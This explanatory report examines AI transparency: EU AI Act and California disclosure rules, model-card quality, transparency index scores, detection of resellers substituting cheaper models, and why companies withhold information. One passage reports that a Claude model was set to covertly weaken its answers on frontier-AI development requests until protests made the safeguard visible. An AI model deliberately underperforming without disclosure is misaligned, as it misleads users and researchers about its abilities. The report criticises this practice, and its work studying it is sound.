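Under the EU AI Act, a downstream developer can ask for information that the public does not get, such as a model's number of parameters. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so the answer may lack detail. The minimum list in Annex XII omits error rates, safety test results and advance notice of changes. A software company could argue that it cannot have a "good understanding" of a model's limitations without error rates, but the Act does not settle the point.

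The bank has no rights under Article 53(1)(b) if it only uses the assistant. Article 13 will be more useful to it, because the instructions must cover the system's accuracy for its intended purpose, the circumstances in which the system may cause harm, and any changes the provider planned in advance. Until Article 13 applies, the bank has to get this information through its contract. The software company may also struggle to write good instructions if it knows little about the model. Article 25 will address this by requiring the company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs.

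Chae and colleagues explain that the documentation duty generally does not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A software company that builds on a smaller open model therefore has to rely on whatever the model's developer chose to publish.

### How good the documents are

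Voluntary documentation is now common, but its quality varies widely. In 2024 Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, Liang's team found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of these names, and evaluation information under 52. A software company comparing ten models may therefore have to read all ten documents in full. Over 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture and test metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially.

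Mamirov and colleagues then used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 AI models, deciding each score by majority vote. Each model's documentation could earn up to four points per topic for information on deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (invented facts) and child safety, so 200 points were available for each topic. The documentation lost 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Hallucinations matter to almost every business customer, yet documentation on them earned only 38% of the available points.

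These scores measure whether an automated search found the information, and the search may have missed some of it. They also don't show whether the information is true. A company could score well by describing its tests in detail even if the tests were poor.

Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, but only 75.2% had any safety-specific fields and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out prohibited uses. Safety sections often contained general warnings, for example that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining what the developer had tested. Developers rarely disclosed in a standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's outputs, so a software company using such a model cannot tell which behaviours or flaws the model may have inherited.

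The most downloaded of these models were no better documented than the rest. Chae and colleagues counted governance-related keywords in each card and found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer mattered more: cards from Meta and Google contained many of these words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. If software companies chose models partly for their documentation, the more popular models would probably have more detailed cards. The result suggests that companies don't choose this way, and that market pressure alone will not improve model cards.

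But the evidence for that conclusion is limited. Counting keywords is a crude measure of depth, since a card can repeat "bias" many times without giving any test results. The study also covered only 500 of the site's most popular models, so it cannot show whether popular models are better documented than obscure ones.

Missing documents can also make it unclear what a company is allowed to do. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards do not mention it and most of the models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Chae and colleagues argue that this licence leaves no room for restrictions on use, and that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a company merely links to. A software company could follow the licence and still break a policy it had never seen, and it is unclear whether that policy would bind it.

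### When a model changes but its name stays the same

Even an accurate document describes a system at one moment. Early in 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

- On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster.
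- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the assistant repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, so that it seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April it told the assistant to keep its answers short, which made its code worse.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. It had announced the first change inside the product, but the other two reached users as unexplained drops in quality. The underlying models had not changed, so their system cards would have been no help. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. When it later ran a broader set, one test showed a 3% drop caused by the instruction to be brief. A business customer with a smaller set of tests could easily miss a change of that size.

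Customers who connected through the API were unaffected, because the changes were in Anthropic's products. The software company therefore has a reason to use the API and control its own instructions. The bank could still be affected, because the software company could make the same kinds of change to the loan assistant.

In the same account, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than two months later, it released Fable 5 with a safeguard that, without telling users, deliberately weakened the model's answers when they asked for help developing frontier AI, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

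Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card, but a developer looking at a poor answer still could not tell whether the model had failed, her question was unclear or the safeguard had intervened. A researcher comparing models could also have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a lack of ability. After researchers and developers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. It now works like the other filters, which switch to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

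Anthropic rewrote the relevant paragraph of the card on 11 June and noted the change in the changelog. The original wording is still available elsewhere, for example in Willison's blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), which quotes it at length. Customers who need to show later what a supplier told them should keep their own copies.

### Detecting a substituted model

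A customer may also receive a different model from the one it pays for. The risk is greatest with intermediaries, which can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers.

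They tested 24 models sold by three of the services, comparing each model's "fingerprint", the patterns in its responses to chosen questions, with that of the model advertised. Eleven did not match, and another three differed substantially. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API but only about 37% through the three resellers, so a hospital that chose a model for its published medical score could have bought a much less accurate one. Fingerprints are probabilistic and cannot prove that a seller intended to deceive. The results do not cover official channels or the other 14 services.

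Honest providers can look suspicious too, because they run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to allow for this. It relies on the fact that a language model gives every possible next word a probability. The tester runs a genuine copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each response would be if that model had written it:

z = (surprise of the response − surprise expected from the genuine model) ÷ standard deviation

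"Surprise" is the sum of −log(probability) over the words, or more exactly the word fragments, in a response. Suppose the expected surprise is 100 with a standard deviation of 8. A response with a surprise of 130 has a z of 3.75. The test then has three steps:

1. Adjust for settings that affect all the responses, such as how randomly the model chooses words, so that the scores centre on zero.
2. Count the responses with a z above 3.
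3. Flag the provider if the count is higher than the genuine model would usually produce under any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

The researchers simulated providers that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching the substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types. API charges for the test were below $0.16. In one combination, however, the substitute was an earlier release of the advertised model, and the test never caught it, even with 400 requests. A provider might use an earlier release to save money.

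The test's highest false alarm rate for an honest provider was 6.9%. At that rate, a customer who ran the test every month would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.931¹²), assuming the results were independent. A single alarm is therefore a reason to test again before accusing the provider.

This test works only if the tester has a copy of the model, which rules out Claude, GPT and other models whose developers do not release them. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test AI agents by comparing how often a model chooses each of its available tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. They warn that tests based on text can falsely accuse honest providers that add their own system prompts. Their method identified all the substituted models across 630 pairs, with a false-alarm rate of 7% when providers added system prompts.

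Few banks will do such tests themselves, but a bank can keep a fixed set of old applications and run them through the assistant every week. This would show whether the recommendations have changed, which matters more to the bank and its applicants than which model is answering, though it wouldn't prove the model's identity.

### Retirement dates and contracts

Developers also withdraw old models, which forces customers to move to new ones. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), down from $10, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory. If the bank had begun a six-month review of Fable 5 at its launch, two newer versions would have appeared before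 the review ended.

According to TrustList, Anthropic says it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, which gives the software company at least a year to plan a replacement. But a retirement date guarantees only that a version will remain available, not that the filters around the model will stay the same. Changes to those filters can alter what customers receive as much as a new version would.

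Contracts can cover some of these changes, though not if the software company downloads an open model. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, a developer provides material "as is", without warranties, and so promises nothing about accuracy, updates or support. The bank could ask a paid supplier for a named model version and for notice before anyone changes the model, its filters or the assistant's system prompt. It could also ask for a record of which model answered each request, the right to test changes itself before they take effect, and the right to end the contract if the new version does worse. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get all this, particularly if its supplier has no such promises from the model developer.

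No contract could have prevented customers from suddenly losing access to Fable 5 in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government had ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Less powerful Claude models remained available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of their own AI users.

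Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. During the 19 days without access, a software company could have switched its assistant to a second model if it had already tested the assistant on that model. Otherwise, it would have had to choose between an untested replacement and no assistant.

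## How much do the leading AI companies make public?

The leading AI companies don't disclose most of what outsiders ask about. In the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 points out of 100. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least. EU law has since pushed most of the best-known developers to describe that data, but usually too vaguely for writers or photographers to tell whether a company used their work.

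### How the Index scores a company

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities run the Index. It covers companies that develop "foundation models", another term for general-purpose AI models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the current version, which asks 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each:

- 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and money.
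- 30 concern the model itself, including its design, test results, risks and release.
- 36 concern its use, including who uses it, what the company prohibits and how it handles incidents.

The points are for disclosure, so a company that publishes alarming test results earns as many as one that publishes reassuring results.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their main model as of May 2025, and seven did. The researchers collected public information on six others, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. Most of the remaining ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined to take part and have no score.

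| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
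| Midjourney | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | 14 | Researchers |

### What companies publish and what they keep back

Companies disclose much more about the rules for using a model than about how they made it or what happens after release.

| Subject | Average share of points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight companies earned no points |
| Amount and type of use | 25% | No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its model |
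| Computing power | 26% | Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much the final training run used |
| Who uses the model and for what | 29% | Seven companies earned less than a fifth of the points |
| How the company obtained its data | 31% | Only IBM named its sources of licensed data |
| Risks | 32% | Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release |
| Release | 69% | Every company published terms of use and a log of changes |
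| Acceptable use | 69% | Every company said which uses it prohibits |

Companies have commercial reasons to publish the items that score well. Terms of use can protect them in court, and good test results attract customers. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model may therefore score highly because it has already seen the questions.

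Companies also rarely disclose basic facts about cost. IBM estimated that one of its small models cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing, and Writer put its own model at $7–8 million. No other company gave a figure. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the main information about the environmental impact of training.

A company can let anyone download its model and still disclose almost nothing about the data used to build it, as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba mostly do. The five companies that make their main model available this way averaged 50 points, against 35 for the others. But IBM accounts for most of that difference, and without it the other four averaged 39.

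The clearest divide is between the four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon), which averaged 68 points, and the other nine, which averaged 29. Companies in this group took the top three places, although one company that refused to take part said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for such businesses. Business customers may demand more information, but four companies are too few to show that this is the reason for the higher scores. All four also wrote their own reports, and companies that did so generally scored higher.

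Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. OpenAI disclosed only two things that Anthropic did not, one about rewards for people who report flaws and the other about rules for keeping and deleting users' data.

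### Did companies become more secretive in 2025?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. The fall is mostly due to a change in which companies the Index covered, though Wan and colleagues describe it as a reversal of earlier progress.

The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions averaged 55 points in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of six. The other 11 points of the 17-point fall came from changes in which companies were included. The five developers that left the Index had averaged 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

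The source of the information also changed, as Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, and the drop might have been smaller if it had taken part and supplied more information. The seven companies that reported in both years lost only about two points on average, because IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points while the other five lost a combined 60.

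Even those two points are hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from the old list, often making them stricter. A company could previously earn a point with a loose description of what its model can do, such as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Some questions became easier, such as one that now asks companies to name only their five largest sources of a given type of data. A company could therefore have disclosed more in 2025 and still scored lower.

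The earlier rise has a similar problem. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies made public new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the improvement came from the researchers' requests and depended on companies' cooperation, which has since weakened. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

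Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth now. Changes to the questions are less likely to explain this, since all six companies faced the same new ones. The evidence supports the conclusion that companies disclose little and fewer cooperate, but it does not show that the industry became 17 points more secretive.

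The latest edition, from December 2025, assessed models from before the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect, so it cannot show what those rules changed.

### What the EU requires companies to say about training data

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act has required the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the training data when it puts a new model on the EU market. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. Free and open-source models are not exempt.

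The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains the template companies must use to summarize their training content publicly. The summary is mainly meant to help people exercise their rights, including copyright and data protection rights. The level of detail depends on where the data came from, because the Commission also wants to protect trade secrets.

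| Type of data | What the summary must include |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of large ones |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Limited information, because the copyright holders know about the deal |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Material scraped from websites | The crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and how they behave, the collection period, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
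| Data from the company's own users | Minimal information about which services it came from |
| AI-generated data | The names of any models on the market that produced it, and a description of any others |

The summary must also cover how the company dealt with copyright holders' objections to data mining and how it removed illegal content. It must give the size of the text, image and other data, but only as one of three very broad ranges. It need not state how much of the total came from each source.

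Suppose a novelist has posted some of her stories on her own website. A company that scraped a million domains has to list the 100,000 that supplied the most content, and her small site probably won't be among them. (Smaller companies can list fewer domains.) If a large online magazine also published one of the stories, she may find the magazine on the list, but the list won't show whether the company used her story. The Commission recommends that companies tell people on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but does not require it. The AI Office won't check whether a company used a particular work.

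The summary could still help her. If it names the company's crawler, she can instruct it not to visit her site in future. If it lists a pirated book collection that includes her novels, she has grounds for a legal claim. Both uses depend on specific names, so a summary without them is of little use to her. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticised the template itself for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures on the size and make-up of datasets, and said that major providers did not meet even this lower standard.

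### From five summaries to eighty

The largest companies published nothing for months. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has tracked compliance since the start of 2026.

| Date | Summaries found | Models that seemed to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assesses the first five summaries. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The fifth was a document about Microsoft's Phi-4 model that followed much of the EU template but was not presented as an EU summary. Under the template's question about whether Microsoft trained the model on public data, the entry reads "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal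 information". Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summary in March.

By the time enforcement began in August, most of these companies had published at least one. The duty had already applied to new models for a year, so the prospect of fines probably influenced the companies more than the duty itself.

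Blankvoort and colleagues check each summary against 242 criteria and give it two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and use it). The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) lists the grades so far, some of which appear below.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
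|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

Only ten of the 64 graded summaries earned a B or better on both measures, all from smaller developers or public projects. A lack of size or resources therefore doesn't explain why the leading companies haven't filled in the form properly.

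The grades do not show who has broken the law, because the researchers count the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory. A company could comply fully and still miss an A. The method also favours some kinds of data. In January, Bria AI scored about 95% for usefulness with a model trained only on licensed material, partly because the template requires little information about such material. One researcher scores each summary and another checks the result, which is less rigorous than the Index's separate scoring.

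The count of missing summaries is also uncertain. It more than doubled between August and December, but companies released new models in that time, and the lab had said it planned to count closely related models separately. Google accounts for 14 of the 46, but it publishes summaries for whole families of models and may think those cover some of the 14. At least one entry may be premature, because Writer's Palmyra X5 was already the company's main model in May 2025 and its summary may not be due until August 2027. On the other hand, the list contains no models from Alibaba, although the lab said in August that Alibaba had recent models and no summary it could find.

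### What the summaries leave out

The most serious omission is that, in August, no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries contained no information about scraped domains. The novelist could not have checked whether even the large magazine's site was crawled.

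Other gaps make the information that companies do give less useful:

- **Versions:** Most providers said that they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. The archive changes with each new collection, so readers cannot work out which pages were in it.
- **Crawlers:** Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, which leaves website owners unable to block them by name.
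- **Wording:** Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.
- **Illegal material:** xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing images of child sexual abuse.
- **Location:** OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. The researchers found some other companies' summaries only by accident.

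If specialists struggle to find a document, few non-specialists, such as novelists, will see it. Smith and colleagues' survey found a similar problem: many users did not know that model cards existed. Here, though, the companies could largely fix the problem by adding a link.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. They included developers that had not published the training data form or had ignored earlier informal questions. The Commission did not name the companies.

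A request for information does not mean that the AI Office has found a violation. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company if it ignores that one too. The Commission can also order changes and fine a company for breaking the rules themselves, up to the maximum that large companies face under Article 50. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream developers, so a software company can now report that it cannot get proper documentation from its model developer.

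### California's twelve questions

California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems available to Californians that a developer released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. A company that substantially modifies someone else's system counts as a developer too, so the software company behind the loan assistant might have duties of its own. The law requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets that covers 12 subjects:

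1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how they serve the system's purpose;
3. roughly how many data points they contain;
4. what types of data points these are;
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers;
9. how the developer cleaned or processed them;
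10. when the data was collected;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

The answers to several of these questions tell readers little. Almost any model trained on large parts of the web will have used copyrighted material and personal information, so readers could predict a "yes" to questions 5 and 7. The novelist needs to know whether her work was included, but the law does not require developers to say which individual works they used. The answer to the first question could help her most, but only if developers name specific datasets.

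OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to AB 2013 by describing broad categories of data, such as public web pages, licensed material, users' data and synthetic data. Neither describes each dataset. The law has no official template, and its phrase "high-level summary" gives companies a reason to say little. xAI challenged the law in court.

The EU template is more demanding than California's law because it requires domain names and the identity of crawlers. California's law is more direct on some points, including whether the data contains personal information. The leading companies have answered both in general terms, so the difference has been small in practice.

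### Use, harm and the missing denominator

Training data matters mainly to the people whose work and personal details are in it. The public also has an interest in what happens once a model is in use. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents to find out what 13 organisations publish about this. For each practice, it rated the progress of the leading organisations separately from that of the rest.

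| Practice | Leaders | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about use | Significant | "Limited" in one place, "moderate" in another |
| Supporting and sharing research on social impact | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and violations of company policy | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The public now knows more than before about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of one million consumer conversations. But the Partnership on AI found that nobody outside the companies knows how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report images of child sexual abuse that people upload or generate, but how often other misuse happens is unknown. Providers collect more feedback about security than about wider safety problems.

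Outsiders need better figures on use, as well as more incident reports, to work out how often incidents occur. Suppose a company discloses 500 conversations in which its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. That is one in 2,000 if the chatbot handled one million medical conversations, but one in two million if it handled one billion. Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed statistics on how much its systems were used, so outsiders usually could not calculate such a rate even with a full list of incidents.

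The Partnership on AI warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on private reports, for example to governments, rather than public disclosure. Private reporting makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it leaves business customers and the public with no way to compare companies.

### What a high score leaves untested

How transparent a company appears depends on what is measured, so a high score on the Index doesn't prove legal compliance. IBM and Writer had the top two scores, 95 and 72, and both answered the Index team's detailed questions about their data. Yet the AI Accountability Lab could not find EU training data summaries for four recent IBM models and two from Writer. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the Index assessed an earlier IBM model and the lab may have missed some documents.

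A company can also earn a point on the Index without disclosing the fact in question, by saying that it lacks the information and naming who has it. Writer earned every point for information about use, and IBM earned 80% of them, although both said that they lacked information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. Admitting this is honest and deserves some credit, but the public still does not learn about actual use.

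The total also gives every indicator the same weight. A company gets as many points for publishing an organisation chart as for disclosing the size of its training data. Two companies with the same total may therefore have disclosed quite different things, so the novelist should look at the scores for data, and the bank at those for risks and changes to the model.

The Index and the grades for EU summaries cannot show whether companies are telling the truth. Researchers can spot a contradiction or an evasive answer, but if a company says it respected every website's objection to scraping, they cannot check the claim because they do not have the training data. A company earns one point on the Index if a third party has direct access to the data, and at most two of the 13 companies earned it.

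There has also been little testing of whether the information helps anyone. The lab's usefulness grades are judgements by specialists who know the template well. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that policies on AI training data pay too little attention to research on effective disclosure and often fall short of their aims. A better test would be to give writers and website owners the published summaries and ask them to find out whether a company had scraped their sites and how to stop it from doing so again.

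## Why do companies withhold information?

Companies withhold information when disclosing it would hurt them more than staying silent. Silence hurts them less than economic theory predicts, because sensible buyers would assume the worst about a company that says nothing, and many buyers don't. AI companies also fear copyright suits, imitation by rivals and misuse of what they publish. These fears justify withholding some facts, but companies withhold far more than that. One company also argues that the US Constitution protects its right to stay silent.

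### Why markets should make companies speak

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers would reveal their quality without a law requiring it, if they know it and can prove it at no cost. Suppose that software companies sell loan assistants whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a bank pays a price equal to the quality it expects. If every company is silent, the bank expects 50 and pays 50, so any company above 50 gains by proving its quality. Once those companies have done so, the silent ones average 25, so companies above 25 do the same. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing its quality.

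Now suppose that disclosure costs 10. While the bank pays 50 for a silent company's product, only companies above 60 gain by speaking. When they do, the average of the rest falls to 30, so companies above 40 speak, then those above 30, then those above 25. The process stops at the quality *t* where speaking and silence pay equally:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20

Companies below 20 stay silent, and the bank correctly pays them 10. But if the bank assumes that silent companies are average, it keeps paying them 50. The process then stops after its first step, and every company below 60 stays silent.

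| Cost of disclosure | How the bank treats silence | Who stays silent | Price for a silent company's product | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sceptically | Only the worst | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Sceptically | Below 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | As a sign of average quality | Below 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 30 | Sceptically | Below 60 | 30 | 30 |

Exactly the same companies can therefore withhold information because a bank is trusting as would do so because disclosure is burdensome or legally risky. Trusting buyers need help noticing what is missing. If the burden or risk is the problem, simpler forms or legal protection for companies that disclose would be more useful.

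A company may also stay silent because it doesn't have the information. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling is incomplete when buyers can't tell whether a seller has the information.

If half the companies have never measured their quality and disclosure is free, those that know their quality is below about 41 can stay silent and pass for untested ones. A company may therefore benefit from appearing never to have run a test.

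Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in the laboratory. A sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then had to act on what they had or had not been told. Senders revealed good news and hid bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and how much they hid depended strongly on those predictions.

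A bank gets little such feedback, because it rarely buys a loan assistant and may never find out what a supplier left out. There is little sign that professional buyers of AI are warier than participants in a laboratory game, though they may be. Chae and colleagues found that the most downloaded models on Hugging Face were no better documented than the rest. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, recommends that policymakers help customers interpret a company's silence. One way is to list models that lack a training data summary, as the AI Accountability Lab does.

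Even sceptical buyers press companies to disclose only information that affects how much they will pay. A bank wants an accurate assistant, but it may not care whether the model was trained on pirated novels. If it doesn't, the developer loses no sales by staying silent about the novels, and market pressure will never make it disclose them.

### Which facts deserve protection?

AI companies and their defenders give six main reasons for secrecy. Each covers some facts and leaves others exposed.

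| Reason | Facts it can cover | Facts it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright liability | Which sites, collections and works the company copied | Error rates, safety tests, energy use |
| Trade secrets | Filtering methods, the mix of data, little-known sources | Whether the data includes personal information, known failures |
| Copying by rivals through distillation | Full records of a model's reasoning, large sets of outputs | Nearly all documentation |
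| Misuse | Unfixed security flaws, exact filter rules | Whether the company tested for a danger, and the general result |
| Privacy | Personal records, users' conversations | Types of personal data, numbers of incidents |
| Cost to small firms | Inventories of every work, facts that only a supplier knows | Facts the firm already has, such as whether it bought its data |

**Copyright** is the reason whose cost is easiest to measure. On 20 July 2026 a federal court approved a $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before costs and fees. The law allows up to $150,000 a work, so the theoretical maximum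 was about $72 billion. In the example above, the disclosure cost for a developer in that position would be far higher than 10.

The settlement also leaves Anthropic open to further legal claims. It covers only listed works, and authors keep any claims about what Anthropic's models produce or about the company's conduct since 25 August 2025. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports lawsuits by about 100 authors and publishers who opted out, and several appeals against the settlement's approval.

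Fear of being sued explains why companies don't disclose their training data, but it is a weaker justification, because the people a company may have wronged need that information. A novelist could check the court's list in the Anthropic copyright case to see whether her books were used, but neither EU nor California law requires companies to publish such a list. The best defence of secrecy is that the law is unsettled. An earlier ruling in the case allowed training on legally purchased books but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), and the settlement set no precedent for other companies. A developer that believes it acted lawfully may still fear the cost of proving it. Lawmakers could reduce that cost by capping damages for companies that disclose their sources, though copyright owners would probably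 object.

**Trade secrets** are harder to assess from outside because the evidence is secret. Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a trade secret must be secret and must be valuable because it is secret. Specific methods qualify more easily than general descriptions. For example, if xAI has invented a better way to filter data, it can say that it filters its data and keep the method secret.

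xAI has argued in court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect. This is plausible for an obscure source that turns out to be unusually useful, but not for public web pages in general. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published summaries under California's training data law, AB 2013, without apparent difficulty, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out.

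xAI also claims that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. Courts weigh the economic harm, the public purpose and whether the owner could reasonably have expected secrecy. xAI's best point may be that the law reaches back to models released since 2022, before California passed it. But in March 2026 the trial judge found that xAI was unlikely to win on this claim as it had presented it. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's account of its own too "generalized" and "abstract", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

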